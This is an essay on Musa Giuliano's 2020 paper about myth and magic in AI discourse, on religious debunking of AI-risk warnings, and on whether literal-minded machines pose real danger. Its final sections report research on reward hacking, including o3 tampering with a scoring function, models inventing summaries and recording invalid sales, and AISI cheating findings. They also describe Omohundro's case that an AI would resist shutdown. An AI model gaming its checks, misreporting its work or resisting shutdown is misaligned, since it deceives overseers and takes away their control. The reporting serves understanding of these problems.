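# Musa Giuliano on myth and magic in the language of artificial intelligence

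## What the essay says

In *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Chilean psychologist Roberto Musa Giuliano collects cases in which people who build, promote or fear thinking machines borrow words and plots from older stories in mythology, fairy tales, religion and science fiction. In this essay, a myth is a traditional story that a culture passes on, and the word does not imply that the story is false. Much of the borrowing concerns superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Musa Giuliano thinks the borrowing has shaped what researchers and the public expect of AI, sometimes for the worse, but he does not think it is a reason to dismiss the danger.

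The journal *AI & Society* published the essay online on 7 April 2020, in its Open Forum section, and later in print in volume 35, pages 1009 to 1024. Musa Giuliano was at the School of Psychology at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, in Santiago. His doctoral dissertation there, *Myths, tests and games* (2019), includes a companion essay on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. In that essay he reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* for what it can teach about empathy towards fellow beings, and in the 2020 essay he returns to the novel for what it shows about risk.

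### From motives to magic

Giuliano begins by asking why anyone would spend a career trying to build a mind. Pamela McCorduck, who recorded the field's early history from its founders in *Machines Who Think* (1979), had collected the guesses of "armchair psychologists": a desire to be like gods, a desire to have children without a woman's help, a Freudian urge to cleanse procreation of sex, and an urge to split off a double who would carry away the evil in one's soul. McCorduck preferred the obvious answer, that understanding intelligence well enough to build a working model of it is one of the most exciting problems there is, and that solving it would tell people what they are.

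Musa Giuliano connects her answer to the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that we truly know only what we have made. If Vico was right, the way to understand a mind is to make one. The physicist David Deutsch has a modern version of this rule: if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. Even Hubert Dreyfus, one of the harshest critics of AI, granted that the limits of computers would teach us something about human intelligence.

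This opening gives researchers a motive other than hubris or the fear of death. Musa Giuliano later quotes Ricardo Rosas, who suspected that the hidden motive is the temptation to play God, and notes that McCorduck would object. She was hardly neutral, though. In *the male gaze*, a chapter of her memoir, she calls the researchers "astonishing visionaries" and writes that she was "enchanted by their vision".

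The second part, "The Sorcerer's apprentice", is about forbidden making. Icarus, Phaethon and the builders of Babel all meet disaster when they reach for powers that belong to the gods, and Victor Frankenstein reaches for the greatest of these, the creation of life. The essay also discusses the golem, a clay man in Jewish legend whom a rabbi brings to life with sacred words. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem. Samuel Butler had gone further in an 1863 newspaper piece, which suggested that people were building their own successors and would in time find themselves "the inferior race".

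On this reading, the golem and the computer are most alike in their dependence on exact wording. A spell works only if the magician gets every syllable right, and a program does only what its code specifies. Wiener drew from this a warning about machines that follow instructions literally. Musa Giuliano points out that the analogy is limited because it treats language as written text and leaves out living speech, with the tone and feeling that help a listener grasp what a speaker wants. He thinks this loss makes Wiener's worry more pressing, since a command without those cues is easier to misread. He also presents the more optimistic view of Allen Newell, who co-wrote two of the first AI programs. Newell thought the dangers were exaggerated and called computing "the technology of enchantment", with which people could build an enchanted land.

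### Faith, fiction and the closing argument

He then moves from fairyland to religion, in a part called "Meet the new faith, same as the old faith". It is mainly about the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence radically surpasses human intelligence and history changes course. The usual argument relies on what the mathematician I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers lists what might follow, from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race.

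Hopes for the Singularity overlap with transhumanism, the movement that seeks to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. Musa Giuliano relies on the historian David Noble and on Robert Geraci for the religious pattern in these hopes, and on the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the hopes themselves. He also points to the pattern outside religion, quoting a critic, Lyle Burkhead, who found the same vision of a mechanised world and a new kind of human in early Soviet communism. In a footnote, he cautions that transhumanists and AI researchers hold many different views, and that treating them as a single front is "a misleading overgeneralization".

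Some people mock such ideas as "the rapture of the geeks". Musa Giuliano also pokes fun at Kurzweil, but he rejects this dismissal, which he regards as a convenient way to avoid thinking about the issue. He recommends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as the most serious treatment of the risks.

The fourth part, "Fiction as Gedankenexperiment" (the German word for a thought experiment), deals with science fiction. Giuliano, crediting the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, distinguishes three routes of influence: stories affect AI researchers, the research affects the stories, and the stories affect the public and policymakers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, is one example of the first route. He said that after reading Isaac Asimov's robot story "Runaround" in 1942, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. Minsky later advised on the film *2001: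 A Space Odyssey* and co-wrote a thriller.

Musa Giuliano draws on psychology to explain why invented events can be useful to a scientist. Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander compare inherited concepts, including fables, to the pitons that earlier climbers left in a cliff. Someone who knows a fable can recognise a new situation that resembles its plot and decide quickly what to do. Keith Oatley and colleagues describe fiction as a simulation that runs on minds, much as a flight simulator runs on a computer. On both accounts, a story lets people think ahead about things that have not happened.

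The same convenience can mislead. A vivid scenario seems more likely than it is, and a familiar one crowds out others that may be more probable or more dangerous. He takes this complaint from Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Musa Giuliano's last example is Roko's Basilisk, an imagined future superintelligence that would punish everyone who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about. He calls the idea far-fetched but reports that it frightened some of the people who work on existential risk so much that they discouraged one another from mentioning it.

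In the closing part, "Denouement", he says that the parallels are real and have influenced researchers and the public, but that they "in no way" invalidate "the very real concerns" of those who lead the discussion of existential risk. However much the language of AI draws on religion and science fiction, he thinks it would be "a grievous blunder" to disregard the possibility that machines will one day exceed human intelligence. He set out the parallels to show how attractive the subject is and so draw new people into the discussion, and he calls amplifying a distress signal "a warranted ethical move".

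A summary that presents *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* as an attack on talk of AI risk therefore reports only half of the essay. The mistake is easy to make because the plain disclaimer comes near the end, on page 1022, and the abstract, which the publisher's free preview gives in full, has only a milder sentence about a call to engage with where the technology may be heading.

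Musa Giuliano argues for the disclaimer only briefly. His main support is a remark by Chalmers that even a small chance of a singularity makes it worth asking how one might unfold and whether people could influence it for the better. That is a good reason to look into the question, but it doesn't establish how large the chance is, and no list of parallels could establish that either.

He worries more about how the subject reaches the public. Facebook chatbots built to practise negotiation drifted away from ordinary English, and the researchers adjusted the reward to keep them to grammatical sentences. In 2017 newspapers reported that the bots had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down. He fears that if such stories keep appearing, people will stop listening to serious warnings, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. Others have also understated what computers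 can do. According to McCorduck, computer vendors tried to reassure nervous buyers by spreading the idea that their machines were "fast morons", able to do only what they were told.

### What a collection of quotations can establish

Musa Giuliano works by setting passages side by side, a computer scientist next to a folktale or a theologian, so that the reader sees the resemblance. He counts nothing himself and tests no effect on readers. Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, went about a similar subject differently: they based their account of AI's rise, from the 1950s to the early 1970s, on a content analysis of articles in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*. (Their "technological myth" is a wider notion than a traditional story. It covers any complex of beliefs about technology that becomes pervasive in a society, though Ballatore and Natale likewise deny that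 it means a bogus belief.)

In the last part of the essay, Musa Giuliano attributes the entanglement with fiction, myth and religion to "a significant percentage, if not a majority" of those who work on AI, but he has no count to support this. Quotations can prove that a parallel exists and that a particular person drew it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because whoever collects them picks the passages that fit.

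The essay retells a story from Mitchell Marcus, a graduate of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which it takes from a book on the Kabbalah by Brian Lancaster. Joel Moses, a pioneer of the laboratory, recalled that at his bar mitzvah his grandfather told him he was descended from the Rabbi of Prague, who made the golem. His grandfather said the golem still existed but was dormant, and taught him the spell to wake it. Moses's colleague Gerry Sussman was speechless, because his own grandfather had told him the same thing. The two men wrote down their spells separately and found that they matched. Their teacher, Minsky, then came out of his office and said that his grandfather had told him too, but that it was all nonsense and he had not believed it for a second.

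Musa Giuliano calls this story "highly dubious" and allows that it may have been a practical joke. He tells it anyway, because it "deserves to be shared", and then looks for support. The theologian Anne Foerst, who worked alongside the MIT researchers, gives a very similar version. Minsky and Moses had told McCorduck that they grew up with a family tradition of descent from Rabbi Löw. But a second telling is weak corroboration, and McCorduck's informants confirm only the family tradition, not the spells. She also reports that they doubted the belief had much influence on them, which is a problem for an essay about influence.

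Moses also told McCorduck that Wiener had counted himself among the rabbi's descendants. According to Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, the ancestor in the Wiener family's legend was instead the medieval philosopher Maimonides. Wiener learned of the legend only at fifteen, when he overheard one of his teachers mention it to his father, who confirmed that there was such a rumour but doubted that it was true. In later life Wiener liked to present himself as a *spiritual* descendant of Rabbi Löw.

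The golem is a late addition to the rabbi's biography. Löw, who died in 1609, was a historical figure but not known as a mystic, according to the Jewish Museum Berlin. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, dates the Prague tales in which he creates the golem from the 1830s onwards. Collet places the first link between Löw and the golem in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but agrees that the best-known version goes back only to the early nineteenth.

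These dates also bear on Musa Giuliano's unhedged claim that *Frankenstein* is a modern retelling of the golem legend, which he gives in its Prague form. Shelley published the novel in 1818, so she cannot have known the Prague tales if Gelbin's dating is right. She might have known an older tale, in print since 1674 and published again by Jakob Grimm in 1808, about a Polish rabbi whose golem grew so tall that it fell on him and crushed him. But Gelbin reports that scholars still disagree about whether Shelley borrowed from the golem tale or its tellers borrowed from her.

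Musa Giuliano quotes Rudyard Kipling's poem "The Secret of the Machines", in which machines warn that anyone who makes a slip in handling them will die, and misdates it to 1943, seven years after Kipling's death. Peter Keating, in his notes on *The Secret of the Machines*, traces the poem to a school history of England that Kipling wrote with C. R. L. Fletcher in 1911. The earlier date doesn't weaken the argument, since it puts Kipling's warning even further ahead of Wiener's. The choice of lines matters more than the date, because the quotation stops at the threat and leaves out the machines' later submission to their human masters.

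## Does a likeness to religion discredit warnings about AI?

Several recent critics start from the same religious parallels as Musa Giuliano but reach the conclusion he rejected. They argue that if talk of superintelligence repeats an old story about the end of the world, it reveals more about old hopes and fears than about machines. Their argument is based on more than a few borrowed words. It is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less trust because of how people came to hold it.

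### Heaven by way of the machine

The historian David Noble, whom Musa Giuliano quotes at length, argued in *The Religion of Technology* that Western technology grew out of religious hopes and still serves them. AI was one of his clearest cases. Its advocates spoke of immortality and resurrection by machine, and the designers of virtual reality hoped to be everywhere at once, like God.

Geraci (2008) made the comparison more exact in *Apocalyptic AI*. He finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian belief about the end of the world. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds the same three elements in popular books on robotics and AI, which he calls Apocalyptic AI. These writers resent the limits of the body and look forward to a virtual world that people will share with intelligent machines. They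 expect to enter it by copying their minds into computers, where endless further copying would make them immortal.

Geraci went further in a later book, writing that nobody in the West, apart from fundamentalist Christian theologians, now has more influence in spreading apocalyptic theology than people who write popular science books about robotics and AI. He acknowledged that many people in these fields do their daily work without thinking about such predictions.

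Ray Kurzweil fits the pattern best. Musa Giuliano remarks that both Kurzweil's followers and his detractors would accept the word "prophet" for him. Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each gain in computing helps produce the next, so growth is exponential. As evidence he points to the shrinking gaps between great steps in history. People have had language for about 1,400 generations, writing for 200, the printing press for 20 and computers for two. He doesn't mind being accused of playing God, and quotes with approval the writer Ramez Naam, who calls it "the highest expression of human nature".

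The tone has spread to the heads of companies, as Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, describes in the Social Science Research Council's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto repeats "we believe" like a creed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has announced that an "intelligence age" is following the industrial one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts peace and prosperity, and says that AI will only bring humanity sooner to where it was already going.

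### From likeness to dismissal

Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, dismisses the warnings most openly. Thelot describes six stages that most stories of a coming upheaval follow: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, a time of suffering begins, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power steps in, and paradise follows. In the AI version, people start with imperfect bodies and minds, live through mass unemployment, and then face a superintelligence that could destroy them. If a few researchers give it the right values, it brings an age of abundance instead. Because the two plots match, Thelot concludes that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings, which are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they bring to the surface. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of apocalyptic predictions with more than 200 entries.

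The Belgrade artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes a longer case in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a paper for the xCoAx conference on computation and the arts. He objects to speculation about advanced AI in general, calling it "utterly frivolous but not harmless", but concentrates on academics who study existential risk and on effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. In his view, both have absorbed a faith in salvation through technology. He writes that "magic", "miracle" or "deity" can usually replace the word "superintelligence" in stories about it without changing the meaning.

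Grba thinks the harm partly concerns money and attention. He reports that one effective altruist funder, Open Philanthropy, gave over $412 million in grants between 2012 and 2024 for the study of AI risks. He also complains that leading AI companies use the danger to argue that only firms like themselves should be licensed to build the most powerful systems.

Most of Grba's objections have nothing to do with religion, so their strength doesn't depend on whether warnings about AI resemble it. He says that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence, and that forecasters have nothing to check their methods against when an event has no precedent. He adds that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about, which leaves it "a mere assumption".

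The likeness supports very little where Grba does rely on it. His word swap may work on loose talk about the future, but it fails on I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. That argument depends on machines being things that engineers design, so it becomes nonsense when it is about a deity that is better than people at designing deities.

Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the usual claim, which another critic, James O'Sullivan, states correctly in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), is that almost any ultimate goal would lead an AI to seek power and resources. On this view, a machine could seek power as a means, without valuing it for its own sake.

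O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the early writing on superintelligence read like medieval theology, ingenious but out of touch with how AI was developing. But he grants that it clarified questions of control and long-term risk, which later helped more practical work.

O'Sullivan's main complaint is political. He argues that executives make themselves look indispensable by warning of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology that might cause it, and that a hypothetical disaster draws attention away from warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm already directs. This is also a debunking argument, but it relies on present motives rather than the ancient ones Thelot cites. The danger could still be real, and O'Sullivan says his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

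These critics all treat superintelligence as little more than speculation. Will Douglas Heaven (2025) is the bluntest, calling a smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality" in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. AI systems have since become much more capable, above all in mathematics and programming, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility of a machine that outdoes people at most intellectual work. That progress doesn't show whether such a machine would be dangerous.

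### The rapture of the geeks

Grba cites Musa Giuliano's essay for the remark that people often deride the Singularity as "the rapture of the geeks". (Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture Christ will take the faithful up to heaven.) The essay does report the gibe, but Musa Giuliano goes on to say that this scornful dismissal "misses the point", and he calls it "a stop sign for a serious analysis of the matter". Grba leaves that out, so anyone who knows the essay only from his paper will think Musa Giuliano agrees with him.

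One of Musa Giuliano's two sources for the gibe about religion is *Our Final Invention* (2013) by James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who had interviewed leading figures in AI and come to fear that machines smarter than people might end the human era. Barrat thought the Singularity movement resembled an apocalyptic religion, with rituals of purification, a dislike of frail human bodies, the hope of eternal life and a more or less charismatic leader. He used the likeness to criticise people who expect superintelligence to save them, while still warning of its dangers himself.

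Musa Giuliano replies briefly to the gibe that warnings about AI resemble religion, quoting Geraci's conclusion that Apocalyptic AI is "the legitimate heir" of the old religious promises and not a bastardised version of them. This counters the mockery but hardly resolves the doubt behind it, because the inherited promises may be false.

He gets more support from David Chalmers's point that even a small chance of a singularity is worth thinking about. Grba objects to this kind of reasoning, though he directs his objection at Bostrom and the effective altruists. They multiply an outcome's value by its probability, so even a minute probability can justify a gamble when the value is astronomical. But nobody knows the probability, and people disagree about the value.

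That is a good objection to large demands on public money, but Chalmers asks only that people think the matter through, which a few people can do at little cost. People still disagree about how much attention the question should take from the harm AI is already doing. Grba and O'Sullivan have a serious case on that point, but the religious parallels don't strengthen it.

### Löwith, Blumenberg and the end of the world

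Thomas Moynihan gives a fuller reply in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024). He writes on the history of ideas and is a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he belongs to the field that Grba attacks. He readily admits the parallels and adds several that the critics miss.

Late medieval theologians, for instance, alarmed themselves by asking what an all-powerful God could do if nothing held him back. They distinguished God's "absolute" power, which covers everything he could possibly do, from his "ordered" power, which he uses without acting immorally or revoking the laws of nature. Moynihan compares this with AI researchers' distinction between "unaligned" systems, whose aims conflict with human interests, and "aligned" ones, whose aims fit them. He also sees the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, who believed that they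 could become divine by throwing off every moral restraint, as forerunners of the people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

Moynihan then turns to an older dispute about what an idea's religious origins prove. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is Christian belief about the end of history in secular form. This was a serious charge, because modern thinkers claimed to have broken with religious dogma and to rely on their own reasoning. If Löwith was right, they had taken their central idea from the faith they thought they had left behind. Thelot's argument has the same form.

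Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1964 that nobody had stolen the idea of progress from the Church. As the world kept failing to end throughout the Middle Ages, people gradually came to feel that they were making history themselves, through discoveries and inventions that added up. Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer about where history as a whole was heading. When they stopped accepting the Christian answer, they still expected one, and they stretched the modest idea of progress to provide it. Blumenberg accepted that the stretched version was often irrational, but he blamed Christianity for promising too much and saw nothing wrong with the idea of progress itself.

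Moynihan gives Bertrand Russell as an example of such a leftover expectation. Though a firm atheist, Russell wrote with something like self-pity about the distant time when the universe will run down and all human achievement with it. Moynihan argues that people feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still thinks they were due it.

He also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe and brings the story to its intended end, whereas after an extinction the physical universe carries on with nobody in it to value anything. Moynihan argued in a 2020 book that the idea of extinction is modern, and Grba himself refers readers to Moynihan's work from that year for the history of the field.

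Thelot's six stages don't fit this distinction well. Thelot writes that the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive in both the Christian story and the AI story. But people who fear extinction do not expect paradise to follow it. Many of them hope that AI will turn out wonderfully, but they see that as the alternative to disaster. Thelot gets all six stages only by combining two alternative outcomes into one sequence.

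Still, Moynihan thinks that traces of the old apocalypse contaminate modern thinking about existential risk, and he suspects that he overreached in this way himself at the end of his book. The mistake that worries him most is the hope that an aligned superintelligence would bring history to a final and perfect state, which people should then lock in for ever without delay or debate. This reminds him of the Christian millennium, the long reign of happiness on Earth at the end of history, and he would rather make the world "survivable rather than solved". He therefore finds the parallels useful as a sign of where wishful thinking may have crept in. Van Geuns agrees. He calls the phrase "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost", in answer to the philosopher Émile Torres, who uses it as an accusation against believers in the intelligence age.

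### From likeness to origin to error

A critic who dismisses a belief because it resembles religion has to show that the belief came from religion and that this origin leaves it unsupported.

A likeness alone doesn't show where a belief came from. Thelot illustrates the stage of near-destruction with an approaching asteroid, and the stage of rescue with scientists who work out at the last second how to divert it. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and any great danger that people might still avert involves someone who warns of it, a threatened disaster and a hoped-for rescue, so a true account of such a danger will look rather like a prophecy.

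Moynihan gives better grounds for a real inheritance from religion, because he traces ideas through the centuries. But he also says that monotheism shaped worldviews throughout Europe, and an influence that nearly everybody shares is no reason to suspect one belief in particular. Van Geuns makes a similar point about eugenics, to which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the ideologies behind AI development. She replies that eugenics was such an ordinary part of early twentieth-century science that a link with it isn't enough to discredit them, and notes that statistics also developed alongside eugenics.

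Statistics also shows that a belief with a bad origin can still have support, because statistical methods have to be judged by whether they work. Similarly, someone who checks the smoke alarm because of a nightmare may find that the battery is dead.

Kurzweil's critics have shown that a forecast can be challenged without mentioning its religious roots. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, said that Kurzweil had offered no sufficient basis for his short-term optimism. The blogger H. P. LaLancette made a stronger objection in a parody that Musa Giuliano retells in a footnote. LaLancette replaced Kurzweil's milestones with the Big Bang, the first life, the digestive tract and the sphincter, found the same shrinking gaps between them, and concluded that the whole universe will one day turn into a giant toilet brush. The parody shows that whoever picks the milestones can produce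 the acceleration, and this objection holds whether or not religion influenced Kurzweil.

Thelot's list of failed predictions is a better argument than the six stages, because a poor record is a fair reason to distrust a method. The list counts heavily against people who work out dates from scripture, and a little against anyone else who names a year. It can't count for much against the possibility of extinction, because nobody would be left to keep the list if a prediction of humanity's end had come true.

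Hearing a great deal of talk about doom should barely change someone's estimate of the danger if such talk would be common either way. In an example with invented numbers, a person starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI is a grave danger. Because people are so fond of apocalyptic stories, doom talk has a 90% chance of arising if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't. Hearing it should therefore raise the person's estimate to about 11%.

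The danger is real in 100 of 1,000 imagined worlds, and 90 of those 100 have doom talk. There is no danger in the other 900, but 720 of them also have doom talk. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 810 worlds with doom talk, or about 11%. Hearing the talk is very weak evidence for the danger, and should raise the person's estimate only from 10% to about 11%.

The debunking argument does have force against someone who took the alarm more seriously than this. Suppose someone starts from the same 10% but thinks that such talk is rare when there is no real danger, arising perhaps 10% of the time. That person would expect as many false alarms as true ones, and so would put the danger at 50%. If Geraci's books then convince them that people will talk of doom in any case, their estimate should drop to about 11%, and the critics are right to press for that correction.

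But the estimate doesn't fall below the 10% at which both people began. It would do so only if doom talk were *more* likely when there is no danger than when there is. A taste for the apocalypse gives no reason to think so, because people who have it will talk of doom either way. O'Sullivan's argument from motives comes closer to providing a reason. A company might advertise the power of its product by warning of dangers it didn't believe in, and such warnings could be evidence against the danger. But he doesn't show that most warnings arise like this, and some come from people with no such product to sell.

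The same reasoning applies to optimistic forecasts about AI. Geraci drew his pattern from authors who promised a heaven, and it still fits their books best. If a likeness to religion were enough to dismiss a forecast, we would also have to dismiss Andreessen's and Altman's promises, not only the warnings.

If a likeness to religion discredited a view, it would discredit the critics' views too. According to van Geuns, Torres grew up among Evangelicals who expected the end of the world, moved on to the New Atheism of the 2000s and then to the pursuit of the intelligence age, and is now an "ardent apostate" from that pursuit. Van Geuns thinks the pull behind these moves is similar to the one that the AI manifestos try to exploit. This history does not make Torres wrong about AI.

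## Do the old tales about magic describe a real danger?

The essay's comparison of computer code to spells leads to a testable claim about machines. Musa Giuliano quotes the literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur, who wrote in 2003 that Renaissance scientists first turned to coded incantations when they tried to make artificial servants, and that programmers now use code in the same way. He also thought that both groups learn a secret language from books, and that outsiders regard both as closed societies whose members can do wonders. Mitchell Marcus, who told the story about the golem spell at MIT, went further in a 1998 speech and called computer scientists "the Kabalists of today".

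Most of this is about programmers rather than their machines. Doctors and lawyers also have a private language and difficult books. The need for exact wording is the part that matters to the question of danger.

### Wiener's literal-minded magic

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener argued that magic in stories is dangerous because it is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what people ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. They receive it as compensation from their son's employer after he dies in a factory accident, which their wish had not ruled out. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine set to win a game would ignore everything except winning by the rules.

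Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is about a different fault. The broom fetches water as the boy wanted, but he has forgotten the words that stop it and nearly drowns. A missing off switch and a badly chosen goal are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Musa Giuliano, however, treats both as slips in the wording of a spell.

Soon after the passage Musa Giuliano quotes, Wiener explains that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something goes wrong. He says the risk of catastrophe is much greater when the checking happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take control.

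Wiener also appealed to the tales as the "accumulated common sense of humanity", which is the weakest part of his case. According to Brian Lancaster, whom Musa Giuliano cites, the golem was neither a servant nor a danger to its makers in the early stories, and both ideas came from changing attitudes to modern science. A holy man enchanted the monkey's paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so it isn't a neutral machine either. The argument doesn't need magic, though. William James wrote in 1879 that a locomotive will carry its train through an open drawbridge "as cheerfully as to ...".

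### A war game with numbers

Wiener's most serious example was a machine that plays a war game. It would try to win even if winning exterminated its own side, unless its programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. He suspected that the United States and Russia were considering letting learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Plan A has a 90% chance of victory and saves 90% of the machine's own side. Plan B has a 95% chance of victory and saves nobody. A machine that scores plans only by their chance of victory picks plan B.

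Now suppose the programmers add the share of people saved to the score, multiplied by a weight *w*. Plan A scores 0.90 + 0.90*w*, and plan B still scores 0.95. Plan A scores higher when 0.90*w* is more than 0.05, so *w* must be above about 0.056. At that weight, saving everyone on the machine's own side counts for only about an eighteenth as much as certain victory.

In this example the repair is easy, but somebody has to think of it first, and it protects only the people it adds to the score. Suppose plan C has a 96% chance of victory and saves 90% of the machine's own side, but its fallout kills everyone in a neutral country. The machine will choose plan C over both of the others at any positive weight, because the score leaves out the neutral country. Wiener likewise concluded that the designer of a goal-seeking machine has to foresee every step, whereas people acting for themselves can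 look a little way ahead and adjust as they go.

### Paperclips and chess

Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, proposed in 2003, takes the same idea to its limit. It is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, even if doing so destroys all life in the universe. Its task, unlike a war game, never ends, and it is powerful enough to overcome any obstacle.

Musa Giuliano points out in a footnote that a machine with a sensible goal could be dangerous too, not only one told to make paperclips without limit. He quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. Nobody would have to program in these behaviors, because staying on and gaining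 computing power would help the robot win more games.

Omohundro's argument goes well beyond Wiener's, because his robot gets hold of the means to do harm by itself. In Wiener's examples, the monkey's paw doesn't struggle when its owner is about to throw it on the fire, and the machine in the war game is dangerous because people have given it weapons. Ordinary chess programs have played better than any human for years without behaving like Omohundro's robot, because they consider only moves on the board. The argument applies to a machine that also makes plans about the world beyond the board, including the people who can switch it off.

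### Would a clever machine be so literal?

Allen Newell hoped for an enchanted land partly because he believed Wiener and others had overstated how rigid a machine's decisions must be. He thought computers could put intelligent behaviour into "all the nooks and crannies of our world".

Newell has turned out to be largely right about rigidity. Wiener thought the brain's chief advantage over the computers of his day was its ability to handle vague ideas, but language models now routinely handle loosely worded requests in ordinary English. They usually interpret these requests correctly from text alone, although Musa Giuliano worried about the absence of tone of voice.

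The best present-day version of the objection is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They imagine a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so an over-literal machine would fail long before it could do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is.

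The reply is that a machine can understand an intention without acting on it. The clearest evidence is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is when an AI system meets the literal wording of its goal in a way its designers did not want. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. That program had no concept of a race, but modern language models can describe what their users want and sometimes cheat anyway.

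In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast piece of code. It wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, handed that in, and disabled a function that the scorer needed to time it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.)

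METR also tried changing the instructions for another task. It ran o3 20 times with each version and counted how often the model began by planning to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results. The rate was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. It was 70% when METR said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked o3 not to take shortcuts. With only 20 runs each, these differences mean little, and METR warns that o3 could probably tell that the medical story was contrived. But neither change stopped o3 from planning to cheat in most runs.

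Wiener described machines that follow the wording of an instruction but miss its intention, whereas a model that cheats after its user has told it not to disobeys both. The literal-mindedness comes from its training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not anyone wanted it. The scoring rule is in effect a second instruction, which the user never sees.

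Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to prevent disaster from AI, gives a harmless example that could have come from a fairy tale. OpenAI wanted to give its models a "nerdy" personality and trained a model to score text for that personality. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so OpenAI's models learned to keep mentioning them.

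### How often models cheat

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison. It uses eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty, and the grading program checked only the answer's format. Some models invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

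Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning, the training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. On Kunvar Thaman's benchmark, which *SpecBench* (2026) cites, the rate rose even more steeply after reinforcement learning, from 0.6% to 13.9%. These results support the idea that training on scores causes much of the problem, though Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had practised particular tricks in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

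Their results on instructions are more encouraging than METR's. Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except one whose rate was already low, and almost eliminated it in the sales task. But the researchers knew which exploit to forbid, and ordinary users often won't.

Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones still cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to break the rules in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break them, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may really have misunderstood the rules, so Wiener's older explanation may still account for part of the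 cheating.

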